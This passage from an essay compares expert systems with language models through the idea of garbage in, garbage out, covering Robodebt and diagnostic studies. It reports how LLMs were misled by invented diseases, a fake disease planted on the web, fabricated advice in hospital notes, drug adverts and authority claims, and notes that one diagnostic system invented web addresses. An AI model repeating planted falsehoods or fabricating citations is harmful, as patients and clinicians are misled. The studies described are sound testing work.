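so the scheme concludes that she was overpaid by $400 in each of 13 fortnights and demands $5,200. In fact she owes nothing.

The yearly total and the rule that reduced the benefit were both correct. The false fact came from the step between them, which turned one yearly figure into 26 fortnightly ones. The total contains no information about when she earned the money, so by the weak reading of GIGO no calculation could recover the dates from it, though her payslips would have shown them.

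The errors also could not be expected to cancel out over many people. People claim benefits when they earn little, so averaging tends to add income to the fortnights when they were on benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely to be true of people without regular full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

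The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports. According to The New Daily (2023), the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

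Robodebt was an automated rule, not an expert system in the engineering sense, because it did not apply a knowledge base drawn from a specialist's reasoning. A specialist would probably have rejected its central step, income averaging, which Whiteford found completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

The case also shows that people may leave a fault in place long after they have found it. Critics attacked the scheme heavily in 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging. Yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report. To fix the fault, the department only had to stop treating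 an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, which required no technical skill.

### Invented diseases in case descriptions

An LLM takes its facts as ordinary text, so a user can give it a false one in any form. In a test published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave six LLMs 300 short patient descriptions written by doctors, each containing one invented disease, sign or laboratory test. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the models endorsed the invention, elaborated on it or treated it as valid in 50% to 82.7% of cases.

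The group then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on OpenAI's GPT-5, found that a warning had a much larger effect.

| Model | Accepted the invention, no warning | Accepted it with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

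Without a warning, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o. With one, it accepted the invention in fewer than one case in twelve.

Lowering the temperature made no real difference, presumably because the chatbots' most probable response was to explain the invented disease. It had helped the chess models because their mistakes were scattered.

This fault is worse than the strong reading of GIGO implies. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that chatbots given one invented word often responded with a confident explanation of a condition or treatment that does not exist. MYCIN would have rejected an invented bacterium as an "unrecognized response".

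The benefit of the warning is hard to judge from the table. Every case contained an invented term, so a model that flagged every term as doubtful would have scored perfectly, and the test could not show how often a warned model would also flag a real disease. A model also passed if it left the invented term out of its answer, which would not alert a doctor to the mistake.

### False advice in hospital notes

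A larger study by many of the same researchers appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers gave 20 LLMs real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation inserted, common health myths from Reddit, and short cases written by doctors. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted about 32% of the false material overall, but almost 47% of it in hospital notes and only 9% in Reddit posts. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note included fabricated advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk, and several models repeated this as ordinary advice.

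Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that for these models the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the false claims were different. In pretraining, the models probably learned from the many web pages that debunk common myths, but nobody had published a rebuttal of a recommendation that the researchers had just made up. Better evidence comes from presenting the same claim in different words, since the models agreed more often when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation.

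Warnings also help with a different fault, unsafe instructions. In an experiment with 20 models, brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). Nineteen of the models improved, but about three-fifths of these choices remained.

### A fake disease on the web

A chatbot can also pick up a false fact that the user never mentioned. Many chatbots search the web and add what they find to the prompt, so a false page can affect a finished model's answers without any further training.

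In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how they put two blog posts and two fake research papers about it online. The papers included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up." That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were replies to questions that described only the symptoms.

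The false papers probably reached the chatbots through web search rather than training data. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* says the answers appeared within weeks, which leaves little time to train and release a new model. Other researchers also took the fake work as real and cited it in a *Cureus* article that the journal later retracted.

By spring 2026 the answers had changed. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that ChatGPT described the disease as probably made up or fringe, while Perplexity, an AI search service, still called it emerging. OpenAI and Google both say their newer models are more reliable, but the improvement in this case doesn't prove it, because by then the web also contained articles exposing the hoax, which a chatbot could simply repeat. A newly invented disease, as in Omar's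 experiments, is a fairer test. The hoax also doesn't show how often chatbots gave wrong answers, because it produced only examples.

### Typing errors, tone and advertisements

An LLM's medical advice can depend on how a patient writes, even when every medical fact in the message is true. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered features of patients' messages that should not affect treatment, such as typing errors and tone. MIT News reports that these changes altered the models' recommendations more often for women. As a result, the models wrongly advised a larger share of women not to seek medical care, judged by human doctors' recommendations.

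Some sensitivity to style might be reasonable, since rewriting a message can make a symptom sound less serious. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests this by giving the altered messages to clinicians as well as models, and asking whether each patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needs further resources such as tests. Changes in gender and style altered the models' answers more than the clinicians', so the models were reacting to something that the clinicians mostly ignored.

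Labels for a patient's social group can have a similar effect. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once without a label and once with each of 32 labels. With several of the labels for sexual and gender minorities, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, whatever the medical facts. GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

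Opinions and advertisements in a prompt can also change a chatbot's answer. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) finds that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone's wrong opinion as fact, and recommends that users hedge such opinions. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment with 12 models and 33 cases in which a clearly labelled advert in the prompt raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

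MYCIN largely avoided these problems because it asked the questions and accepted only certain kinds of answer. A physician could not enter an advert, and a worried tone could not change the result of a stain. The same design also kept out useful facts, such as a cholera patient's severe diarrhoea.

### When wrong figures give right answers

An LLM can use any text it is given, which also lets it correct some errors. Babbage was asked whether wrong figures could give right answers, and with an LLM they sometimes can. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes LLMs as better at handling slang and typing errors than earlier language programs, though unusual dialect and irrelevant details can still mislead them. If a patient writes that she takes "metforman" for her diabetes, the other letters and the disease are enough to identify metformin. The 9% figure for Reddit is also encouraging,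 since the models resisted about 91% of the common myths.

An error can be corrected only if the other information available is sufficient. Suppose a nurse records a patient's temperature as 73.5°C. No living patient can be that hot, so the figure must be wrong, and swapping the first two digits gives a plausible 37.5. A conventional program can reject 73.5 if someone has written a rule about the permitted range. An LLM can often suggest the correction without such a rule, because its training text contains much about body temperature and typing mistakes.

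Now suppose the nurse types 38.5 instead of 37.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patient's true temperature is w, given the typed figure t, is proportional to

P(t | w) × P(w),

that is, how often someone would type t for w, multiplied by how common w is. Say one in 1,000 readings of 37.5 gets typed as 38.5, genuine readings of 38.5 almost always get typed correctly, and 37.5 is three times as common among such patients. The two explanations then have weights of 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 for a slip and about 1 for a real fever. The chance of a slip is only 0.3%, so a program that corrected the figure would nearly always be wrong.

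Robodebt's false incomes were of this second type, since $1,000 a fortnight is an ordinary wage. An LLM could not have recovered the real earnings from the yearly total either. If the file had included a dismissal letter dated halfway through the year, an LLM might have detected the conflict, but the averaging rule would not have used the letter.

### Why a model answers when the input makes no sense

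Learned systems can be brittle in the way McCarthy described in expert systems, and the bank's simple model shows why. Suppose it uses only the share x of income that goes on debt payments, and training has produced

s = 2 − 4x.

An applicant with no debt has an estimated 88% chance of repaying, and one with x = 0.4 has 60%. If a clerk types −0.4 by mistake, s becomes 3.6 and the estimate rises to 97%. A negative share is impossible, but the formula still produces an estimate, which is higher than any real applicant could get. If the clerk types 40 instead of 0.4, the estimate is practically zero. The formula doesn't test whether x makes sense, so the bank has to add a separate check.

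An LLM works on the same principle with far more parameters. Whatever text it receives, it computes a probability for each possible next token, and these always add up to 1. In ordinary writing, a disease's name is usually followed by a discussion of the disease, and rarely by a statement that it doesn't exist. Fine-tuning on questions paired with helpful answers can strengthen the model's tendency to follow this pattern. The model can decline to answer only by generating text that does so, and training has to make that text probable enough.

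Image classifiers provided an early and striking example of brittleness. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a classifier give the wrong answer. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy traced much of the effect to simple addition. In a model that adds up weighted pixel values, changing every value by a small amount ε in the most harmful direction changes the score by

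ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

With 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score changes by 15, which is enough to turn a probability of 0.06% into 99.94%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.04. Developers can now train classifiers on deliberately altered images, which makes them harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. This has reduced the weakness but not removed it, and models that handle both images and text also have it.

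### Training a model to decline

Whether a model learns to decline depends partly on how its developers score its answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability p of being right does better on average by answering whenever

p > c/(1 + c).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess is worthwhile. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A developer who rewards correct answers and doesn't penalise mistakes is therefore training the model to guess.

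Some models now object to nonsense much more often than others. BullshitBench, a public test, contains 100 questions that sound technical but make no sense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that until the second half of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Anthropic's Claude models then began to object to more than 70% of them. *BullshitBench v2*, by the test's creator, petergpt, reports that in May 2026 the chat version of GPT-5.5 objected clearly to 34 questions and partly to another 39.

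Greater ability alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Arena, a company that compares AI models, found that letting a model reason for longer usually made it worse at detecting nonsense, except among Anthropic's models. Longer reasoning may give a model more time to construct an answer to a question that has none. Arena concludes that developers can train models to object. This is plausible, but Arena inferred it from comparing finished models, not from an experiment on training. BullshitBench has the same limitation as Omar's test, since a model that objected to every question would get full marks.

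A model that objects too readily would give poor advice on anything new. A doctor might ask about a disease that researchers identified after the model's training ended, just as *Legionella* was missing from MYCIN's list. The name of a real new disease is as unfamiliar to the model as the name of an invented one. A web search can often tell them apart, but for a time a search for the invented disease bixonimania could have turned up two research papers.

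## Diagnosis by expert system and by language model

Most of the comparisons so far have been between expert systems and learned systems that did different work, often decades apart. Diagnosis allows a more direct test because some older medical programs are still in use, so researchers can give them and an LLM the same patient cases.

### Thirty-six unpublished cases

Massachusetts General Hospital first developed DXplain, an expert system for diagnosis, in 1984. Its knowledge base covers more than 2,680 diseases and 6,100 findings, such as symptoms and laboratory results, with hundreds of thousands of entries linking the two. A doctor enters a patient's findings, and DXplain returns a ranked list of diseases that could explain them. Clicking on a disease shows the findings that support it.

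*Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with the versions of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 available in March 2024. The test used 36 difficult cases that three academic medical centres had written up from real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had not been published, so the LLMs were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

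The LLMs received each case as ordinary text, with a request for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so doctors had to translate every case. Three physicians marked the findings in each case. Two of the researchers, who did not know the diagnoses, then took every finding that at least two of the three had marked and matched it to a DXplain term. Numerical laboratory values became words such as "high" or "normal".

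| Cases out of 36 with the right diagnosis | DXplain, all findings | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the first 25, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |
| Anywhere in the first 25, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the first five, without laboratory results | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |

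None of these differences between DXplain and the LLMs was statistically significant. When laboratory results were included, DXplain led ChatGPT-4 by three patients, so the title of the press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, is too strong. An earlier paper, *Comparative Study to Evaluate the Accuracy of Differential Diagnosis Lists*, reported a similar result. The commercial program Isabel Pro identified the right diagnosis in 87.1% of 201 cases and ChatGPT-4 in 82.1%.

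Details of the test may matter as much as the choice of system. Another researcher had given GPT-4 the same 36 cases, and its first six suggestions included the right diagnosis 61% of the time. Feldman and colleagues consider this close to their own 64%, but their figure counts all 25 suggestions. In their test, ChatGPT-4's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 36% of cases. Different prompts or more lenient scoring could explain the gap between 61% and 36%, which is much larger than the one between ChatGPT-4 and DXplain.

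DXplain also did less well when the researchers entered only the findings that physicians considered relevant, which is how doctors use it in practice. In that test, with laboratory results included, it listed the right diagnosis in 23 cases, the same number as ChatGPT-4. The three physicians often disagreed about what was relevant. In a sample of the cases, half of the findings marked as relevant were marked by only one of them. Two doctors describing the same patient could therefore get different lists from DXplain, even though it always treats the same findings the same way.

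### What went wrong in DXplain and in the LLMs

Each case went into DXplain in four versions, with or without laboratory results and with all findings or only the relevant ones. In nine cases, no version produced the right diagnosis. The knowledge base contained all 36 diseases, so none of these misses came from a missing disease, unlike MYCIN's failure with *Legionella*. Feldman and colleagues traced the misses to several causes.

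Some of DXplain's errors came from faults in its knowledge base. One patient had cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal blood proteins clump together in the cold, and DXplain's profile of the disease lacked the protein that the laboratory had found. Another had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, after three weeks of chest pain. DXplain counted such a long history too heavily against that diagnosis. An editor could correct either fault by changing the disease's entry.

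In other cases the facts were sparse or contradictory. One patient with bleeding around the brain had none of the classic signs and had been ill for two weeks, which is unusually long. According to the notes, a head scan had shown no such bleeding. A specialist might well have missed the diagnosis too.

The remaining cause, a preference for common diseases, is a design choice that is usually sensible. Suppose that one disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, and that a patient has fever, chills and anaemia. Say these occur together in 20% of people with the common disease and 80% of people with the rare one. The two explanations then have weights of

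0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 and 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.000008,

so the common disease is 25 times as likely, although the rare one fits the symptoms better. If 25 common diseases fit about equally well, the rare one drops off the list. This will be right for most patients in an ordinary clinic, but a collection of difficult cases probably contains many more of the exceptions.

The editorial *Large Language Models for medical applications* describes a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 complex cases. The models' success depended more on how often a disease appeared in the medical literature than on how many people had it. An LLM may therefore be more likely than DXplain to diagnose a rare disease that doctors often write about, and less likely to diagnose a common one that they seldom write about.

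Feldman and colleagues give no similar list of causes for the LLMs' misses. They describe LLMs as mostly black boxes and name some general weaknesses: the same question can produce different answers, answers can contain invented facts, and LLMs typically do not explain the reasoning behind their suggestions, although newer ones increasingly cite references. These weaknesses do not come from a count of errors in the 36 cases.

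### Different patients missed

The systems often failed on different cases. If a case counts as solved when any version of it produced the right diagnosis, DXplain solved 27 of the 36, ChatGPT-4 solved 24 and Gemini solved 22. DXplain solved 7 of the 12 that ChatGPT-4 missed and 9 of the 14 that Gemini missed, and each LLM solved 4 of the 9 that DXplain missed. Together, the three systems solved 33.

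If DXplain and ChatGPT-4 failed independently of each other, they would be expected to share

36 × 9/36 × 12/36 = 3

misses. If their weaknesses were as similar as possible, they would share nine. They actually shared five, so the errors overlapped somewhat more than chance would produce, perhaps because a case with misleading facts is hard for any system.

The count slightly overstates the benefit of combining the systems. DXplain had four attempts at each case and the LLMs had two. A doctor who consulted all three systems would also read 75 suggestions instead of 25, and a longer list from one system might have included some of the diagnoses it missed. Still, the result is what one would hope for from two kinds of system with different sources of error. DXplain's gaps come from what its editors left out or weighted badly, and there is no particular reason for an LLM trained on a large amount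 of text to have the same gaps.

### Answers that change from one run to the next

The lack of repeatability that Feldman and colleagues mention is easy to overlook in a test. If researchers repeat a prompt and the right diagnosis ranks higher for some patients and lower for about as many, the model's average score will barely change. But a doctor usually asks once about a single patient, so the changes don't average out.

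Some models newer than those in Feldman's test vary considerably in how well they answer the same case from one run to the next. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports a test in which researchers gave several models 54 cases, running each case three times per model, and scored the answers out of 15. GPT-5.1's average score was unremarkable, but its scores for a single case differed by up to 11 points between runs. The standard deviation between its runs averaged 2.69 points per case, compared with 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 1 for the others.

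A doctor cannot reliably catch ChatGPT-4's mistakes by asking several times and distrusting any answer that changes, because the model can repeat the same mistake and its wrong answers were mostly no less stable than its right ones. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compares its correct and incorrect diagnoses of medical exam cases under five styles of prompt, and finds no significant difference in repeatability under four of them.

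Another possible warning is a poor fit between the diagnosis and the case. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used a separate small LLM to measure how predictable older chatbots' suggested diagnoses were, given the text of 392 case reports. The right diagnoses were generally more predictable than the wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. However, the measure did not reliably rank the right diagnosis above the strongest wrong one, which is the comparison a doctor most needs.

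### Exomiser and rare diseases

A much larger study compared LLMs with Exomiser, a program that many diagnostic laboratories use for rare genetic diseases. Exomiser ranks diseases by how closely their profiles resemble the patient, and can also use genetic data. Like an expert system, it depends on knowledge that people have compiled, in this case profiles of each disease's features, but it does not reach its conclusions by applying if-then rules. The profiles use the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary that runs from general terms to specific ones.

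The ontology allows partial credit for near misses. Suppose a patient has a missing thumb and a disease profile mentions a short thumb. Both fall under a more general term for abnormal thumbs. One common method finds the most specific term that covers both features and scores the match as −log₂ of the share of diseases with that term, so rarer terms score higher. If 1 disease in 64 affects the thumb, the match scores 6 points. If two features share only a general term for nervous system abnormalities, and half of all diseases have that term, the match scores 1.

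*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) tested Exomiser and seven LLMs on 5,213 published cases covering 378 diseases, using no genetic data. OpenAI's o1-preview was the best LLM.

| Right diagnosis | Exomiser | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the first three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
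| In the first ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

With so many cases, chance cannot explain the difference, but the form of the cases may explain part of it. Curators had translated each patient's description into ontology terms, and software built the LLMs' prompts from those terms rather than from the original description. On the other hand, the original reports were public, so some may have been in the LLMs' training data.

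Another reason may be that LLMs have not learned the disease profiles well. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* compared curated lists of rare disease features with lists produced by six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. It scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features they shared by the total number of distinct features across the two. Two lists of 20 with three features in common would score 3/37, or 0.08. The median score was below 0.10 for every model. Accepting near matches narrowed the gap between the models' lists and the curated ones but did not close it.

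Each team had a stake in the older tool in its study. Feldman's group works at the laboratory that develops DXplain, and Hoffer co-wrote a 1987 paper describing it. The 2025 preprint by Reese and colleagues lists the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, among its authors' affiliations. The leading LLM in each study dates from 2024.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), who had a stake in LLMs doing well, found the opposite. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* presents their diagnostic system, DeepRare, which is built around an LLM. In their tests on symptoms alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without any tools ranked the right diagnosis first in an average of 33.4% of cases. It outperformed two older programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, but the comparison did not include Exomiser.

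### Newer models with curated knowledge

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) later tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, on 873 cases from the collection that Reese and colleagues had used. On its own, GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 22.9% of cases. That is close to o1-preview's 23.6%, but the two groups chose and scored their cases differently, so the figures don't show that LLMs have failed to improve. However, they give no evidence that using a newer model is enough to match Exomiser.

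The same model reached 59.6% as part of a system called liteOdyssey, in which it follows a diagnostic procedure and consults medical databases. The procedure is written in ordinary English and has eight phases, such as proposing candidate genes and looking for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The group based the procedure on how its specialists worked, then ran it on 50 cases. A second LLM criticised each run and proposed changes. A clinician accepted a change only if it made medical sense and did not worsen the results on the 50 cases. MYCIN's builders worked similarly, with an expert correcting the rules wherever the program went wrong. The check on earlier cases guards against XCON's problem, in which a sound new rule could spoil results that had been right.

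Nguyen and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. The figures below are the share of cases with the right disease ranked first, counting only exact matches.

| What GPT-5.4 had | 573 varied cases | 150 cases of diseases that are hard to look up |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's features only | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| The better prompt and medical databases | 48.7% | 30.7% |
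| The full procedure, with its databases | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Better prompt wording did not improve the model's performance here. In the varied cases, most of the gain came from access to knowledge that people had collected and checked. In the harder cases, the procedure added an equal gain. This fits the weak reading of GIGO, since a prompt can't supply disease facts the model never learned.

The gain was much smaller for 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigation. With GPT-5.3 and a version of the procedure adapted to such patients, the share of patients for whom the right disease was ranked first rose from 16.7% to 20.4%. These patients are harder to diagnose, but the earlier figures may also be too favourable. The 873 cases came from published reports, and liteOdyssey can search PubMed, an index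 of medical papers, so it could sometimes have found the report on the patient it was diagnosing.

### Combining the two

DeepRare uses an LLM to direct more than 40 tools, including Exomiser. Zhao and colleagues tested it on patients with genetic data as well as recorded symptoms. Among 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, it ranked the right disease first in 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. Among 162 at a children's hospital in Hunan, the figures were 63.6% and 58.0%, a difference of nine patients. *RareCollab* (2026) describes another LLM-based system that found the right answer more often than Exomiser in patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network.

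Three specialists examined 200 cases that DeepRare got wrong when given only symptoms. In 41%, its reasoning was sound but gave some findings the wrong weight. For instance, it sometimes gave too much weight to certain antibodies that occur in many conditions and too little to a very low enzyme level that points to one particular disease. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one and could not tell the two apart by symptoms. Factual errors in the reasoning accounted for only 2.5%.

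The most common fault is thus the same kind as DXplain's in the aortic dissection case, a finding with the wrong weight. DXplain's editors can look up that weight and change it, but DeepRare's LLM weighs the findings anew for each patient, so there is no single entry to correct. DeepRare does give references for its reasoning, and in a separate check specialists judged 95.4% of them accurate. Some of the rest were web addresses that the system had made up.

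In another arrangement, an older tool chooses the candidates and an LLM ranks them. *LA-MARRVEL* describes such a system for finding the gene behind a patient's disease. An LLM working from a prompt alone ranked the right gene first in about 12 to 15% of cases, fewer than Exomiser did, but the combination did better than either. The LLM can only reorder the candidates it receives, so the older tool's list limits how often the right answer can come first. In Reese's test, perfect reordering of Exomiser's first ten diseases would have put the right one first in at most 58.5% of cases.

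Feldman and colleagues would rather have an LLM extract the findings from a doctor's notes and match them to DXplain's vocabulary, which would remove the slowest step in their own study. They have tried this in preliminary work. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an LLM identifies the symptoms and a formal reasoner makes the diagnosis. It processed 1,000 cases for $7.61, about half the cost of GPT-4o, but took 49 minutes instead of 27. The weak point is the handover between the two parts, because if the LLM misreads a note, the expert system receives a term that is valid but wrong for the patient, just as MYCIN would if someone misread a stain.

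Feldman and colleagues also suggest using an LLM to find faults in DXplain's knowledge base. When the LLM lists a correct diagnosis that DXplain missed, the developers could ask it which findings support that diagnosis and check whether DXplain's profile of the disease includes them. A person would still decide whether to change the profile, so a fact the LLM invented could be caught before it enters DXplain.

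Much of the research now combines the older tools with LLMs. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes this as a shift away from replacing the tools, and cites a 2026 comparison in which the tools and LLMs again solved different cases. The combined systems have the best published results, but mostly in tests that their own developers ran on patients with known diagnoses. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a short comment on DeepRare, notes that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

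## Is modern AI merely an expert system? The arguments

DXplain and DeepRare both sometimes gave a finding too much or too little weight. Similarities like this support the view that modern AI is merely an expert system on a larger scale. There are serious arguments for this view, including one that is older than the electronic computer.

### The case for sameness

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine (reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology). She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

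Lovelace also came close to stating GIGO. Astronomers had published conflicting values for about 295 numbers that describe disturbances in the Moon's motion, and they disagreed about the sign of 14 of them. Lovelace thought the disagreements could come from mistakes in calculation, errors in observation, or both. She claimed only that the engine would remove the mistakes in calculation, which she considered the more usual cause. The engine could not have corrected errors in its instructions either. The table of operations in her own notes has one division the wrong way round, and an engine that followed it exactly would have produced a wrong number.

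Her argument extends easily to learned systems. People choose the training data, write the training program and set the size of its steps. Repeating the training with the same data, starting values and random choices produces the same parameters, apart from small rounding differences. When training ends, the parameters are as fixed as MYCIN's rules. On this view, the parameters are rules that people wrote indirectly.

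Critics have also called both kinds of system brittle. Douglas Lenat began building a huge knowledge base called Cyc in the 1980s to cure the brittleness that McCarthy had complained of in expert systems. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about LLMs. They report that ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. It also failed a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus argue that people seldom write down what everybody knows, so little of it appears in an LLM's training text. MYCIN had a similar gap in the case of the cholera patient.

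Both kinds of system can also give wrong answers with no sign of uncertainty. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists overconfidence among 15 ways LLM applications fail, and warns that other programs may act on an invented fact because nothing marks it as an error. MYCIN's bad advice on cholera likewise looked just like its good advice.

These are real similarities, though two or three conversations with a chatbot from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The Romeo example also differs from the cholera case because ChatGPT had just written that Romeo dies and then failed to use that fact, whereas MYCIN could not represent the danger to the patient at all, so no question could have brought it out. Adding the missing knowledge would fix MYCIN's fault but not ChatGPT's.

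### What Turing and Wiener replied

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Some people took her to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who held the opposite view wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

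This reply is sound, but it applies to expert systems too. Clancey believed each of his three umbrella rules was valid but did not foresee what they would produce together. Turing's remarks on learning machines separate the two kinds of system more clearly. He expected that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what went on inside it. He also distinguished between a machine breaking down and a machine reaching a false conclusion. A machine that generalises from experience will sometimes reach a false conclusion even when it is working perfectly.

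Learned systems can make errors that come from neither of Lovelace's two sources, faulty calculation and faulty observation. The pneumonia models did correct arithmetic on apparently accurate records, yet they learned the false generalisation that asthma protects patients. MYCIN did not generalise from cases, so it could acquire a false generalisation only if a person wrote one down.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener went further, arguing that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and that this can make them dangerous as well as effective. One of his examples was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat its author. Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, because it may act too fast for them to intervene.

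Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal that year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". So Samuel, who built one of the first successful learned systems, held something close to the weak reading of GIGO.

Samuel and Wiener could both be right. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and the method of learning, and everything the program did followed from these and from the games it played. But he did not supply the moves that beat him, and he could not have listed them beforehand. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the input, Samuel's statement is true of every program, even the one in a pocket calculator, so it cannot show that an LLM is an expert system in particular.

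### A knowledge base and a model of one

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, has a more specific objection to equating modern AI with expert systems. In *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (2024), he describes LLMs as statistical models of knowledge bases rather than knowledge bases themselves.

His example is a database of where four business leaders work. It lists Phil Knight in Oregon and Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Marc Benioff in California. If someone asks about Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island and is not on the list, the database returns "unknown". A statistical model of the same four entries gives California a probability of 75% and Oregon 25%.

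Both programs lack the same fact, but only the database shows that it is missing. This difference in output is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds of system fail alike. The statistical model has its own advantage, because it can mark a person's age entered as 2023 as a probable error, while the database will store it unless someone has written a check.

The example exaggerates the contrast in some respects. An LLM is trained on far more than one table, so Lynch's name may appear elsewhere in its training data, and developers can train it to decline questions it cannot answer. Expert systems, for their part, do not always indicate when a case is outside their knowledge, as the cholera case showed. Still, Dietterich cites research in which real LLMs did worse when the true answer was unusual, often replacing it with a more probable one. DXplain's preference for common diseases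 can have a similar effect, but its developers chose that preference and can adjust it.

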